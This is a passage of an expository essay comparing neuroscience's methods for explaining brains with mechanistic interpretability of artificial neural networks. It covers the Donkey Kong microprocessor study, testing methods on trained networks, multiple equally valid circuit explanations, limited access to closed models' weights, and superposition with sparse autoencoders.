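Jonas and Kording used the remaining methods to look for joint activity. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were very weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together.

Weak correlations between pairs can produce strong group effects because they add up. If 64 units vary equally and the average correlation between two of them is 0.05, the variance of their total is about 4.2 times what it would be if they were independent (1 + 63 × 0.05). Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects in neurons, and have often expected it to reveal how the neurons interact. The chip produced this combination through very simple interactions.

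Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors gave signals that resembled recordings of brain waves. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power was spread over frequencies in a way that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system is at a critical point. Jonas and Kording had expected a few sharp peaks. They know that these rhythms are by-products of the computation and provide little evidence of how information flows through the chip.

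Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality to five regions of the chip with known functions. This method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past provides. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But in Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the circuit diagram, a researcher could not have told which results were correct.

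The final analysis, which covered all 3,510 transistors, came closest to neuroscience's population-level explanations. It used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each unit's activity as a sum of a few shared signals, none of which can be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

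These matches are real, and the chip does depend on the signals, since it would stop without its clock. Researchers often take such a match in a brain as evidence that the variable matters to the brain's function. In the chip, the match explains very little about how the processor handles information. The clock is prominent because it drives switching all over the chip. Changing the number in a register from 4 to 5 changes only one binary digit. This barely moves a point in a space with 3,510 axes, but it could determine which instruction the chip runs next. A method that keeps what many units share tends to discard such a change, just as it discards the neurons that Humphries calls soloists.

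### Complete data were not enough

If missing data were all that kept neuroscientists from circuit-level explanations, these analyses should have produced one, because Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor and a perfect wiring diagram. Methods that examined one unit at a time made some units wrongly appear specialized, while methods that examined groups found the clock signal. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data are "in no way sufficient" for a real understanding of the brain. They still think the wiring diagram was useful, because nobody could have built the simulation without it. But a simulation that runs Donkey Kong, like the oracle described earlier, predicts the processor's behavior without explaining it.

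The measurement-limits argument might still hold indirectly. Neuroscientists developed most of these methods for small, noisy samples and may keep using them on larger ones. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, makes this point about the tuning of single cells, which became important partly because researchers could once record only one neuron at a time. If so, old instruments can influence explanations long after better ones have replaced them. This version of the argument is hard to refute over a short period because it implies that methods will change, but more slowly than the data.

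The study also doesn't favour either Sherringtonians or Hopfieldians. The right explanation of the 6502 describes its parts and connections, but that is because its engineers designed it from them. A Hopfieldian can fairly say that Jonas and Kording chose a system with a circuit-level answer, and that population methods might do better on a system that computes with distributed patterns.

### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

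The study divided neuroscientists before it appeared in a journal. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people who heard Jonas present it at a workshop said they had thought of the same experiment years before, while others said it took the analogy too far and attacked a straw man.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably to the same situation, while engineers design chips to respond identically. Brains have spare circuits that can compensate when others fail. A chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas learning physically changes a brain's connections. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502.

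Jonas and Kording accept that such differences are large and advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. It has no noise, one type of component and few modules, and it is roughly the scale of a worm's nervous system. They see no reason why the same methods should work better on something more complicated.

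That answer deals with noise and size but not with the separation of software from hardware. All three games run on the same transistors, and the program that makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is held outside the processor. Searching the processor for parts specific to one game was therefore bound to mislead. The same search makes more sense in a brain, where learning a skill changes some connections and not others. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that removing single neurons in a worm or a fly can markedly change behaviour.

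The chip also differs from a brain in how many spare circuits it has. Losing any one of almost half its transistors stopped all three games, which is nothing like the effect of losing a single neuron in a mammal. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster contrasts the chip with young zebrafish studied by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues. The researchers imaged nearly every neuron while moving stripes made the fish swim, then destroyed small groups of cells whose activity had followed the swimming. The fish changed their behaviour in varied and often subtle ways. Destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often. Such graded effects carry more information than whether a game starts, but are harder to interpret.

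In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, Sejnowski proposed reversing the experiment. He observed that a logic analyser, an instrument for reading digital signals, works very well on chips but would fail completely on a brain. A method can therefore fail on one kind of system and succeed on another, so the chip experiment doesn't prove that tuning curves or dimensionality reduction fail in neuroscience.

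The chip study does support the more modest conclusion that a strong tuning curve, or a component that matches a known signal, can appear in a system where it explains almost nothing. A single example is enough to establish that. A neuroscientist who finds such a curve or component in a brain therefore needs further evidence before calling it an explanation. Sadtler and colleagues had such evidence, because their manifold predicted which cursor mappings monkeys would struggle to learn, and the chip study does not undermine that result.

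### Three games and no controls

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that starting a game uses many parts of a processor at once. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. They also concede that their data, which cover only the start of three games, leave out many aspects of the chip's computation. They kept to the games partly because biologists can't load a simple program into an animal.

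They reply that neuroscience has the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement. This understates how much experimenters control. In the dot-watching task, the monkey sits in the same place and makes the same kind of decision on every trial, and only the dots change. Whatever stays constant largely cancels when researchers compare trials with leftward and rightward motion.

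A similar experiment on the chip would use two otherwise identical programs, one adding 2 and 3 and the other adding 2 and 4. The transistors that behaved differently would mostly be those that carry or use the second number, and they would lead a researcher towards the register that holds it and the adder that receives it. Comparing Donkey Kong with Pitfall is more like comparing a monkey that is eating with one that is climbing a tree.

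Given this reply, the chip study leaves open the possibility that complete recordings and a wide range of well-controlled experiments would together be enough. Jonas and Kording recorded every unit, but in very few situations, so they could not learn the function of a part that did nothing distinctive in them. The model of the simulated zebrafish that failed on a new kind of motion had a similar weakness. Better recording equipment would not have helped in either case, because the experiments were too narrow.

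### Better methods or better theories

Critics who complained of a straw man had a point about the methods. Jonas and Kording say they tested a "naïve use" of techniques that graduate students learn, and that newer ones might do better. Their factorisation could detect only linear relationships, although transistors respond nonlinearly. They did not look for a hierarchy or compare several different processors. They also report each analysis as a single pass, whereas a scientist would normally use one result to design the next experiment.

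Benster suggests stimulating small groups of units while recording others, which the microprocessor experiment did not do. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then on a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, then move on to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results could produce a hierarchy that would satisfy an engineer. This procedure would probably work on the 6502. In the worm, Randi and colleagues have done something like the first step by stimulating neurons one at a time, but the later steps require knowing which neurons form a module.

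Newer methods can have the same problem. Researchers now often compare artificial networks with recordings from the brain and treat a good match as evidence that the brain works like the network. *System Identification of Neural Systems* tested this practice by replacing the brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks whose design was known. The usual techniques did not consistently identify the right design.

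*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study needed a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, rather than more data. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and Jonas told Science News that the results were a reason to push for more testable theories. Brown had reached much the same view three years earlier.

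The fruit fly's compass shows how much a theory can help, because theorists had in effect described it in advance. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with this circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons. Its author worked out which connections mattered and used optimisation to find connection strengths that would make the circuit hold a heading. This succeeded where the chip analysis had failed, but the author already knew that the circuit tracks heading.

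Nobody has that starting point for most of the cortex. Jonas and Kording warn that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. If the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, guessing may never find the right one. A theory can also lead researchers to find what they expect, as reflex theory did. The need to guess complicates the measurement-limits argument whether or not the brain is simple, because a shortage of theory is a different problem from a shortage of data. Better data would still help researchers reject wrong theories sooner.

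### How engineers understand chips

*Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (Coward, 2024) describes how engineers understand a chip without thinking about all its transistors at once. They can follow a whole operation of a personal computer as an exchange between a few large modules, such as the processor, the memory and the keyboard interface. This description is short but approximate. For more precision, they look inside one module and follow a smaller part of the operation through its circuits, and can continue down to gates and single transistors. Each more detailed description covers less of the operation, so it remains small enough for one person to hold in mind.

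The method depends on translating between the levels. Coward says that engineers can do this because every level uses the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. A high-level instruction is a sequence of smaller instructions at the level below. The analyses of the 6502 produced findings about transistors, regions and the whole chip, but no translation connecting them.

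Coward argues that brains also allow a hierarchy of this kind, although they work nothing like computers. A brain that shares neurons between similar tasks needs fewer of them, but sharing makes it harder to learn one behaviour without disturbing another. Natural selection should favour a compromise, in which neurons exchange much information within their group and little with other groups. Coward finds this pattern in the cortex's roughly 150 areas, in the columns within each area, and even in the branches of single neurons.

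Coward proposes that every level of the brain detects conditions and recommends behaviours, instead of using instructions and data. For example, when a person sees an unfamiliar dog, the cortex detects many conditions related to the dog, its movements and who is nearby. Each condition adds weight to several possible behaviours, such as warning a companion. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select the behaviour with the most weight. At the finest level, synapse strengths determine both the conditions and the weights.

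This proposal is specific, but the evidence for it is weaker than the comparison with engineering suggests. Engineers can translate between levels because they wrote the higher-level description first and built the chip to match it, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the levels and the translation at the same time. Dense connections within a group of neurons show that the neurons interact a great deal, but not that they perform one type of operation. Jonas and Kording note that even specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas, and Benster says that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain.

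Coward also uses the comparison to criticise population models. Models that treat neurons as more or less identical have reproduced seizures, anaesthesia and the rhythms of sleep, but no specific cognitive process. Engineers use similar approximations to calculate a computer's heat flow and electrical noise, but never to design its features, because these features depend on exactly how each transistor connects to the others.

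The criticism is fair for models that average over neurons, but it doesn't apply to most of the work described as Hopfieldian, because a state space keeps neurons with different responses separate. A state space usually lacks the translation that Coward asks for, from the trajectory to the connections that produce it. The account of the fly's compass includes both the ring and the known cells that move activity around it. It is the closest thing in neuroscience to an engineer's pair of adjacent levels, and one of its levels describes a population.

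### Testing the methods on artificial networks

The chip study's most lasting proposal may be that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems they can check. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends doing this, even with trivial systems, to test theories of tinnitus, the perception of sound when there is none. Since the chip study, researchers have disagreed mainly about which system to use.

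Lindsay argues for testing neuroscience methods on artificial neural networks, which researchers can record and alter completely. Their units add up weighted inputs and respond nonlinearly, and many units work in parallel, so they satisfy the assumptions behind many of these methods better than a processor does. The networks don't have to work as the brain does, because a useful method should be able to reveal how two animals, or an animal and a network, solve a task even if they solve it differently.

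Nobody designs a trained network's solution, so nobody knows the right answer in advance. Lindsay counts this apparent drawback as an advantage. Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock among their six components because they could compare them with 25 known signals. Someone who already knows the answer may credit a method with finding it, and may design methods that find only the kinds of answer they expect.

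Lindsay proposes grading a method by what happens when researchers act on its results, instead of checking those results against a known answer. The lowest grade is for results that are null or impossible to interpret. The next is for results that offer some intuition but no clear next step, and the one above that is for results that suggest a specific experiment. A method earns the highest grade only if the experiment confirms the prediction.

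For example, suppose a network learns to recognise handwritten digits despite visual noise, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits. If performance doesn't improve, the analysis hasn't explained the network. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and to publish every outcome, since failed analyses usually go unreported.

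By this standard, the clock component in the 6502 falls short of the highest grade, because Jonas and Kording never tested the effect of altering the chip's activity along it. Tuning curves have had some tests in artificial networks, and they did poorly. Lindsay cites several studies in which the strength of single units' preferences mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would assume. In some cases, networks with stronger preferences performed worse.

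Grace Lindsay and David Bau made the case again in 2023. In their abstract, which appears in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, they call such work a "much-needed test" of neuroscience's tools. One drawback is that a network trained by trial and error, unlike the 6502, may have no short explanation. Lindsay thinks networks and brains alike should have some description more compact than a full list of weights and activity, but admits there is no guarantee that it will be satisfying.

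A method that passes would still have to be validated on neurons. Lindsay (2023) says in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* that finding a mechanism in an artificial network is only indirect evidence for the same mechanism in the brain, and that researchers will still need better ways to manipulate real circuits.

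## What full access to an artificial network removes, and what it leaves

Lindsay's proposal to test neuroscience methods on artificial networks depends on how completely researchers can inspect those networks. Each unit in a network turns its weighted inputs into a number called its activation. The computer running the network must store every weight and calculate every activation, so whoever controls the computer can read and change them all, whereas no neuroscientist has such full access to a brain.

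Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies what happens inside artificial networks. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he lists reasons this is easier than studying a brain.

### What becomes of each limit

Researchers who study an artificial network don't have to work from a sample of its units. Olah says it is not unusual to record how every unit responds to millions of natural stimuli. If the recording proves inadequate, researchers can go back to the same units, which have not changed. Qian and colleagues found mistakes in models fitted to 5 per cent of a network's neurons. Those mistakes came from leaving out the other 95 per cent, so recording every unit removes their cause.

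Full access also removes recording noise. The same input produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences, so researchers can study a single event without averaging over many trials.

A network's weights give the strength and sign of every connection, which a connectome usually lacks. They also include every route a signal can take, whereas the worm's connectome omits the signals that neuropeptides carry. Olah says that researchers willing to look can sometimes read an algorithm directly off the weights, though this is tricky.

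Researchers must end an experiment when the animal tires, but they can keep running inputs through a network for as long as they can pay for the computing. They can also build an input for a particular unit by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the unit's activation, a method called feature visualisation. If the result shows a whole dog's head, the unit probably responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur.

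Interventions are also much more precise in artificial networks. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light, but researchers can set any unit in an artificial network to any value or change a single weight. In one of Olah's examples, researchers removed units from an image generator and trees disappeared from its pictures. In another, they made a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy without affecting its other skills.

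Olah adds two advantages that have little to do with recording. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network, so they all know that a certain unit in the vision network InceptionV1 detects cars. Vision networks also reuse the same weights at every position in an image, which leaves far fewer distinct units to explain. The early stages of InceptionV1 have about 1,000, few enough for a person to examine one at a time, while the human primary visual cortex has roughly 150 million neurons. Language models are harder to study this way, since even GPT-2 small, an early one, has more than 36,000 neurons.

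### A reason that does not carry over

A neuroscientist with a small, noisy sample and no wiring data may have no alternative to population-level explanation. Researchers with full access to an artificial network do have alternatives, so poor measurement cannot justify population-level explanation there. If they still explain the network by the joint activity of many units, they need a different reason. The network may compute that way, or a unit-by-unit account may be too long to follow. They may also be using methods borrowed from neuroscience that were designed for poorer data.

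Recording inside a network can reveal differences in mechanism that its outputs don't show. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks of noisy units. In one, each of four units receives input from the other three. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Given the same input, both networks are equally likely to produce a given output two steps later, so no number of these trials could tell them apart. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

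Leaving even one unit out of a recording can hide a network's mechanism, as incomplete recordings did in Qian and colleagues' simulations. Some four-unit networks that He and colleagues found produced identical recordings when only three units were recorded, although the networks differed almost as much as four-unit networks can on a measure of how far the units work as a single system.

According to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah drew a stronger conclusion in a 2026 talk to neuroscientists: language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. This would follow if the two differed only in how well we can measure them, but some brains have features that make them easier to explain and that a trained network may lack. The fly's compass, for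 example, was easier to explain because of its recurring cell types and orderly layout.

### Choosing the units and covering the inputs

Work on the 6502 microprocessor had already shown that complete data about a system don't by themselves explain it. Researchers with full access to an artificial network still have to choose what to describe.

Suppose two units have activations a and b, and a unit in the next layer receives 3a + b. We could instead describe the pair by their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. The next unit then receives 2s + d, which is the same number. Both descriptions are exact, and we can't tell from the weights alone whether a and b or s and d correspond to anything meaningful.

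*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A method that looks for meaningful neurons may find some even if the network doesn't organise the computation neuron by neuron. The paper suggests checking neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population. If the finding is a population pattern, the check is whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

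Researchers also can't test every input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Researchers can see everything that happens inside the network on any one prompt, but they have to generalise from a sample.

Small samples can mislead researchers. He and colleagues examined claims that a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, are enough to carry the answer to a task. Researchers commonly test such a claim on a batch of prompts and accept it if the success rate exceeds a threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

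He and colleagues devised a stricter test that continues until the evidence is strong enough. They applied it to 223 claims about seven language models and confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough takes many more interventions, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000, more than anyone could perform on a mouse. But the results cover only the kinds of prompts the researchers sampled, and a model might handle other kinds differently.

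### Two algorithms for one table

Full access also doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit. In the earlier example, an animal should respond to a tone or a light but not to both. One algorithm checks whether either signal is present and whether both are, then responds if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether the tone is alone and whether the light is alone, then responds if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so behaviour can't distinguish them.

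If a network used only one of these algorithms, we could tell which by looking at its units. But suppose a network has a unit for each of the four intermediate steps. Its output unit adds the activations of "either", "tone alone" and "light alone", subtracts that of "both", and responds if the total exceeds ½.

| Situation | Either | Both | Tone alone | Light alone | Total | Respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
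| Neither signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Light only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both signals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If we delete "tone alone" and "light alone", the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the network still follows the rule. If we delete "either" and "both" instead, we get the same totals. Each remaining pair is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and the two circuits use different algorithms. Of the 16 possible subsets of these four units, six follow the rule. Even though we know every weight and activation, reproducing the behaviour isn't enough to identify one subset as *the* circuit.

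Further interventions show that neither pair of units fully explains the network's behavior. If we delete "both" from the full network, the network wrongly responds when both signals arrive, which someone who thought only the "alone" units mattered would not expect. If we force "both" on while only the tone sounds, the total is 1 and the network still responds, which someone who thought only the other pair mattered would not expect. An accurate account has to include both routes, so it is longer than either simple one.

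We can interpret even a single unit in two ways. Suppose a unit receives two signals, and its activation is 0 with neither, 1 with just one and 2 with both. It detects "at least one signal" if we count any activation above ½ as "on", but "both signals" if we count only activations above 1½.

### How many explanations fit a trained network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks that had learned the exclusive-or rule. One network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

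They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could follow the rule on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 combinations of interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

The researchers also started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched the network for places where each might be carried out. A set of units passed if it responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

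Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but this effect faded after four rules. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

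These networks are tiny, and many of the explanations may differ only in trivial ways. Evidence from language models is more mixed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions. To name the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, a model must get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz recorded the activations of a group of 12 neurons on a question about the first step and copied them into the model as it processed the full question. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that a few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

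This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. It is plausible, though, because a low-confidence answer takes less to change.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, circuits that share few connections can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some will produce almost the same result, much as different handfuls of coins can have the same value.

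*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that different circuits need not mean different computations. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. The circuits extracted from each model may therefore be approximate descriptions of the same mechanism.

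That answer doesn't cover every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, in a similar check, the circuits in another set were not interchangeable. So researchers who find two circuits have to test whether they do the same thing.

Another problem with matching an algorithm to a network is that someone has to decide how to translate activations into the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They even achieved a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match came from the translation. Restricting the translation to linear formulas avoids this result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly,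 and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with several explanations that work. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and predict the same results. But the rival accounts of the four-unit network predicted different effects of damage, so someone who wanted to repair it would need to know more than which circuits reproduce the rule.

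Gao and Ganguli suggested studying all the models that fit the data. Scientists studying how yeast controls cell division found an astronomical number of networks that could do the same, only 3 per cent of which were more robust than the yeast's own. This approach could reveal which properties all networks that solve a task share. Circuit size may not be one of them. When He and colleagues trained 30 networks to perfect accuracy on one task, they found that the smallest set of units that could carry the relevant information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

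### The method still affects the result

Hu and colleagues argue that every inference about a network's mechanism depends on how researchers measure the network. Their examples include feature visualisation, which can produce convincing images that have little to do with what the network computes.

Yavuz tested 12 selected neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The drop occurred because this removed a steady signal that the model needed, not knowledge about a particular capital. The 12 neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answers.

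Hu and colleagues add that a network can react to an intervention in ways that hide what the missing part did. When researchers disable attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate. Something similar happens in zebra finches, which stop singing normally when scientists suddenly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. This problem remains even though researchers can intervene far more precisely in artificial networks than in brains.

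The choice of settings can change most of the circuit that researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for the circuit that a language model uses to complete a range of years with a later year. They found a circuit with 28 connections using one version of a standard method and a circuit with ten using another. The reported overlap implies that the two shared only three connections. Both reproduced the model's answers about equally well, differing from the model on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

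The circuits are unstable partly because a connection matters more for some inputs than for others. In GPT-2 small, the effect of removing a connection typically varied across inputs by about half its average size, even when the researchers calculated it exactly. With a popular shortcut for estimating these effects, the variation was larger than the average effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard therefore separate this instability from the problem of several explanations fitting equally well. Better estimates and more inputs might reduce the first problem, but no amount of data of the same kind will resolve the second.

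Measurement still matters in artificial networks, but differently than in brains. Siegle and colleagues had no independent standard for judging between imaging and electrode recordings of brains, whereas Yavuz could apply two kinds of intervention to the same artificial neurons on the same questions and see why the results differed.

### What has changed since 2015

The largest model that He and colleagues tested has 7.6 billion weights, so a full list of them would help a reader no more than a complete wiring map of the motor cortex. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that when two explanations are equally faithful, the one with the shorter description is better. But even the shortest faithful explanation may still be too long for a person to follow.

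Gao and Ganguli wrote in 2015 that researchers did not meaningfully understand networks they knew completely, and that nobody had a suitable benchmark for such understanding. The first claim no longer holds in general. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how machine learning, which was once concerned mainly with prediction, has developed a field devoted to finding the mechanisms inside networks. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, reports that a team at Anthropic has found many phenomena in trained networks and traced some of them to specific mathematical structures in the model. He and his colleagues can put error rates on claims about which parts of a model are sufficient for a task.

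Batson also says that researchers lack a strong theory of why training produces these structures. Researchers have explained parts of networks but still have not agreed on what would count as explaining a whole one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), it also has no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, as small as possible or likely to generalise.

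### Who has full access

Most of these studies used models whose weights anyone can download. Companies usually keep the weights of leading commercial models private, so outsiders can only send in text and read the reply. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model that gives users its internal states. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most current third-party evaluations also rely on inputs and outputs alone.

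OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Researchers who study AI say the restriction hampers independent safety research and makes results harder to reproduce. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT access did not meet their request for weights and training data.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who can see a model's activations might be able to reconstruct some of its weights. As a middle course, it suggests letting them study the model on the developer's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

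For now, an outsider studying a leading commercial model has less access to its internals than a neuroscientist with a single electrode has to a brain, since the neuroscientist can record one neuron. This can be a serious limitation. In the two small networks of He and colleagues, the outputs gave no evidence about which mechanism had produced them. Researchers can inspect the internals of open models, but a closed model may use a different mechanism for the same task.

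## Which kind of explanation full access has produced

If the measurement-limits argument is right, researchers with full access to artificial networks should explain them in terms of single units and the weights between them. Many started there. Most later moved to patterns across many units, and in late 2026 some began to move back. They had full access throughout, so a change in what they could measure can't explain either move.

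### Why researchers left single units

In early studies of image networks, researchers found units that seemed to detect one thing, such as a curve or a car. Others were harder to explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small language model, a person rated how interpretable its neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

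Some neurons also seemed easier to interpret than they were. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give an example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace the move away from neurons to three observations. Single neurons responded to unrelated inputs, the way a network represented something seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. All three concern how the networks appeared to be organised, not missing data.

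### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for confusing units was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a network must record whether a text is in French, contains computer code or is a recipe, but has only two units. It can give each feature a direction across the pair:

- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, like the arrows of neurons A, B and C in the population vector. If several features are present, their directions are summed. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero.

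| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French recipe | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit represents a single feature, but the network identifies all three correctly as long as only one is present at a time. If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of texts, two or more will appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. A network that gave each unit its own feature and left out the third would be wrong on about 100 texts out of 10,000. Superposition is no longer more accurate when each feature is present half the time.

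In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two units. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

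Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. If they are right, a circuit-level explanation exists, but its parts belong to the larger network, which nobody has built.

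Elhage and colleagues relate superposition to the population codes of neuroscience, but superposition differs from the mixed selectivity that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys. In this example, each unit adds up the features it helps to store, whereas the mixing that mattered in the monkeys was nonlinear. A network may mix features because it has too few units, while a brain may mix them because mixing makes more rules available.

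### Undoing the mixture

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover features from superposition. It learns a long list of directions, usually many more than there are units, and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. If x is the pattern of activity, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature (zero or more), training tries to make this quantity small:

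‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With two units, principal component analysis can find at most two directions, but a sparse autoencoder can find all three in the example because it relies on only a few being present at a time.

The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn features that the network doesn't have. A French recipe produces the activity (0.5, −0.87), which the autoencoder can describe with two features at full strength. But if it adds a fourth direction for "French recipe", one feature is enough and the penalty is halved. Researchers would then find a French-recipe feature, even though the network stores French and recipes only as separate features.

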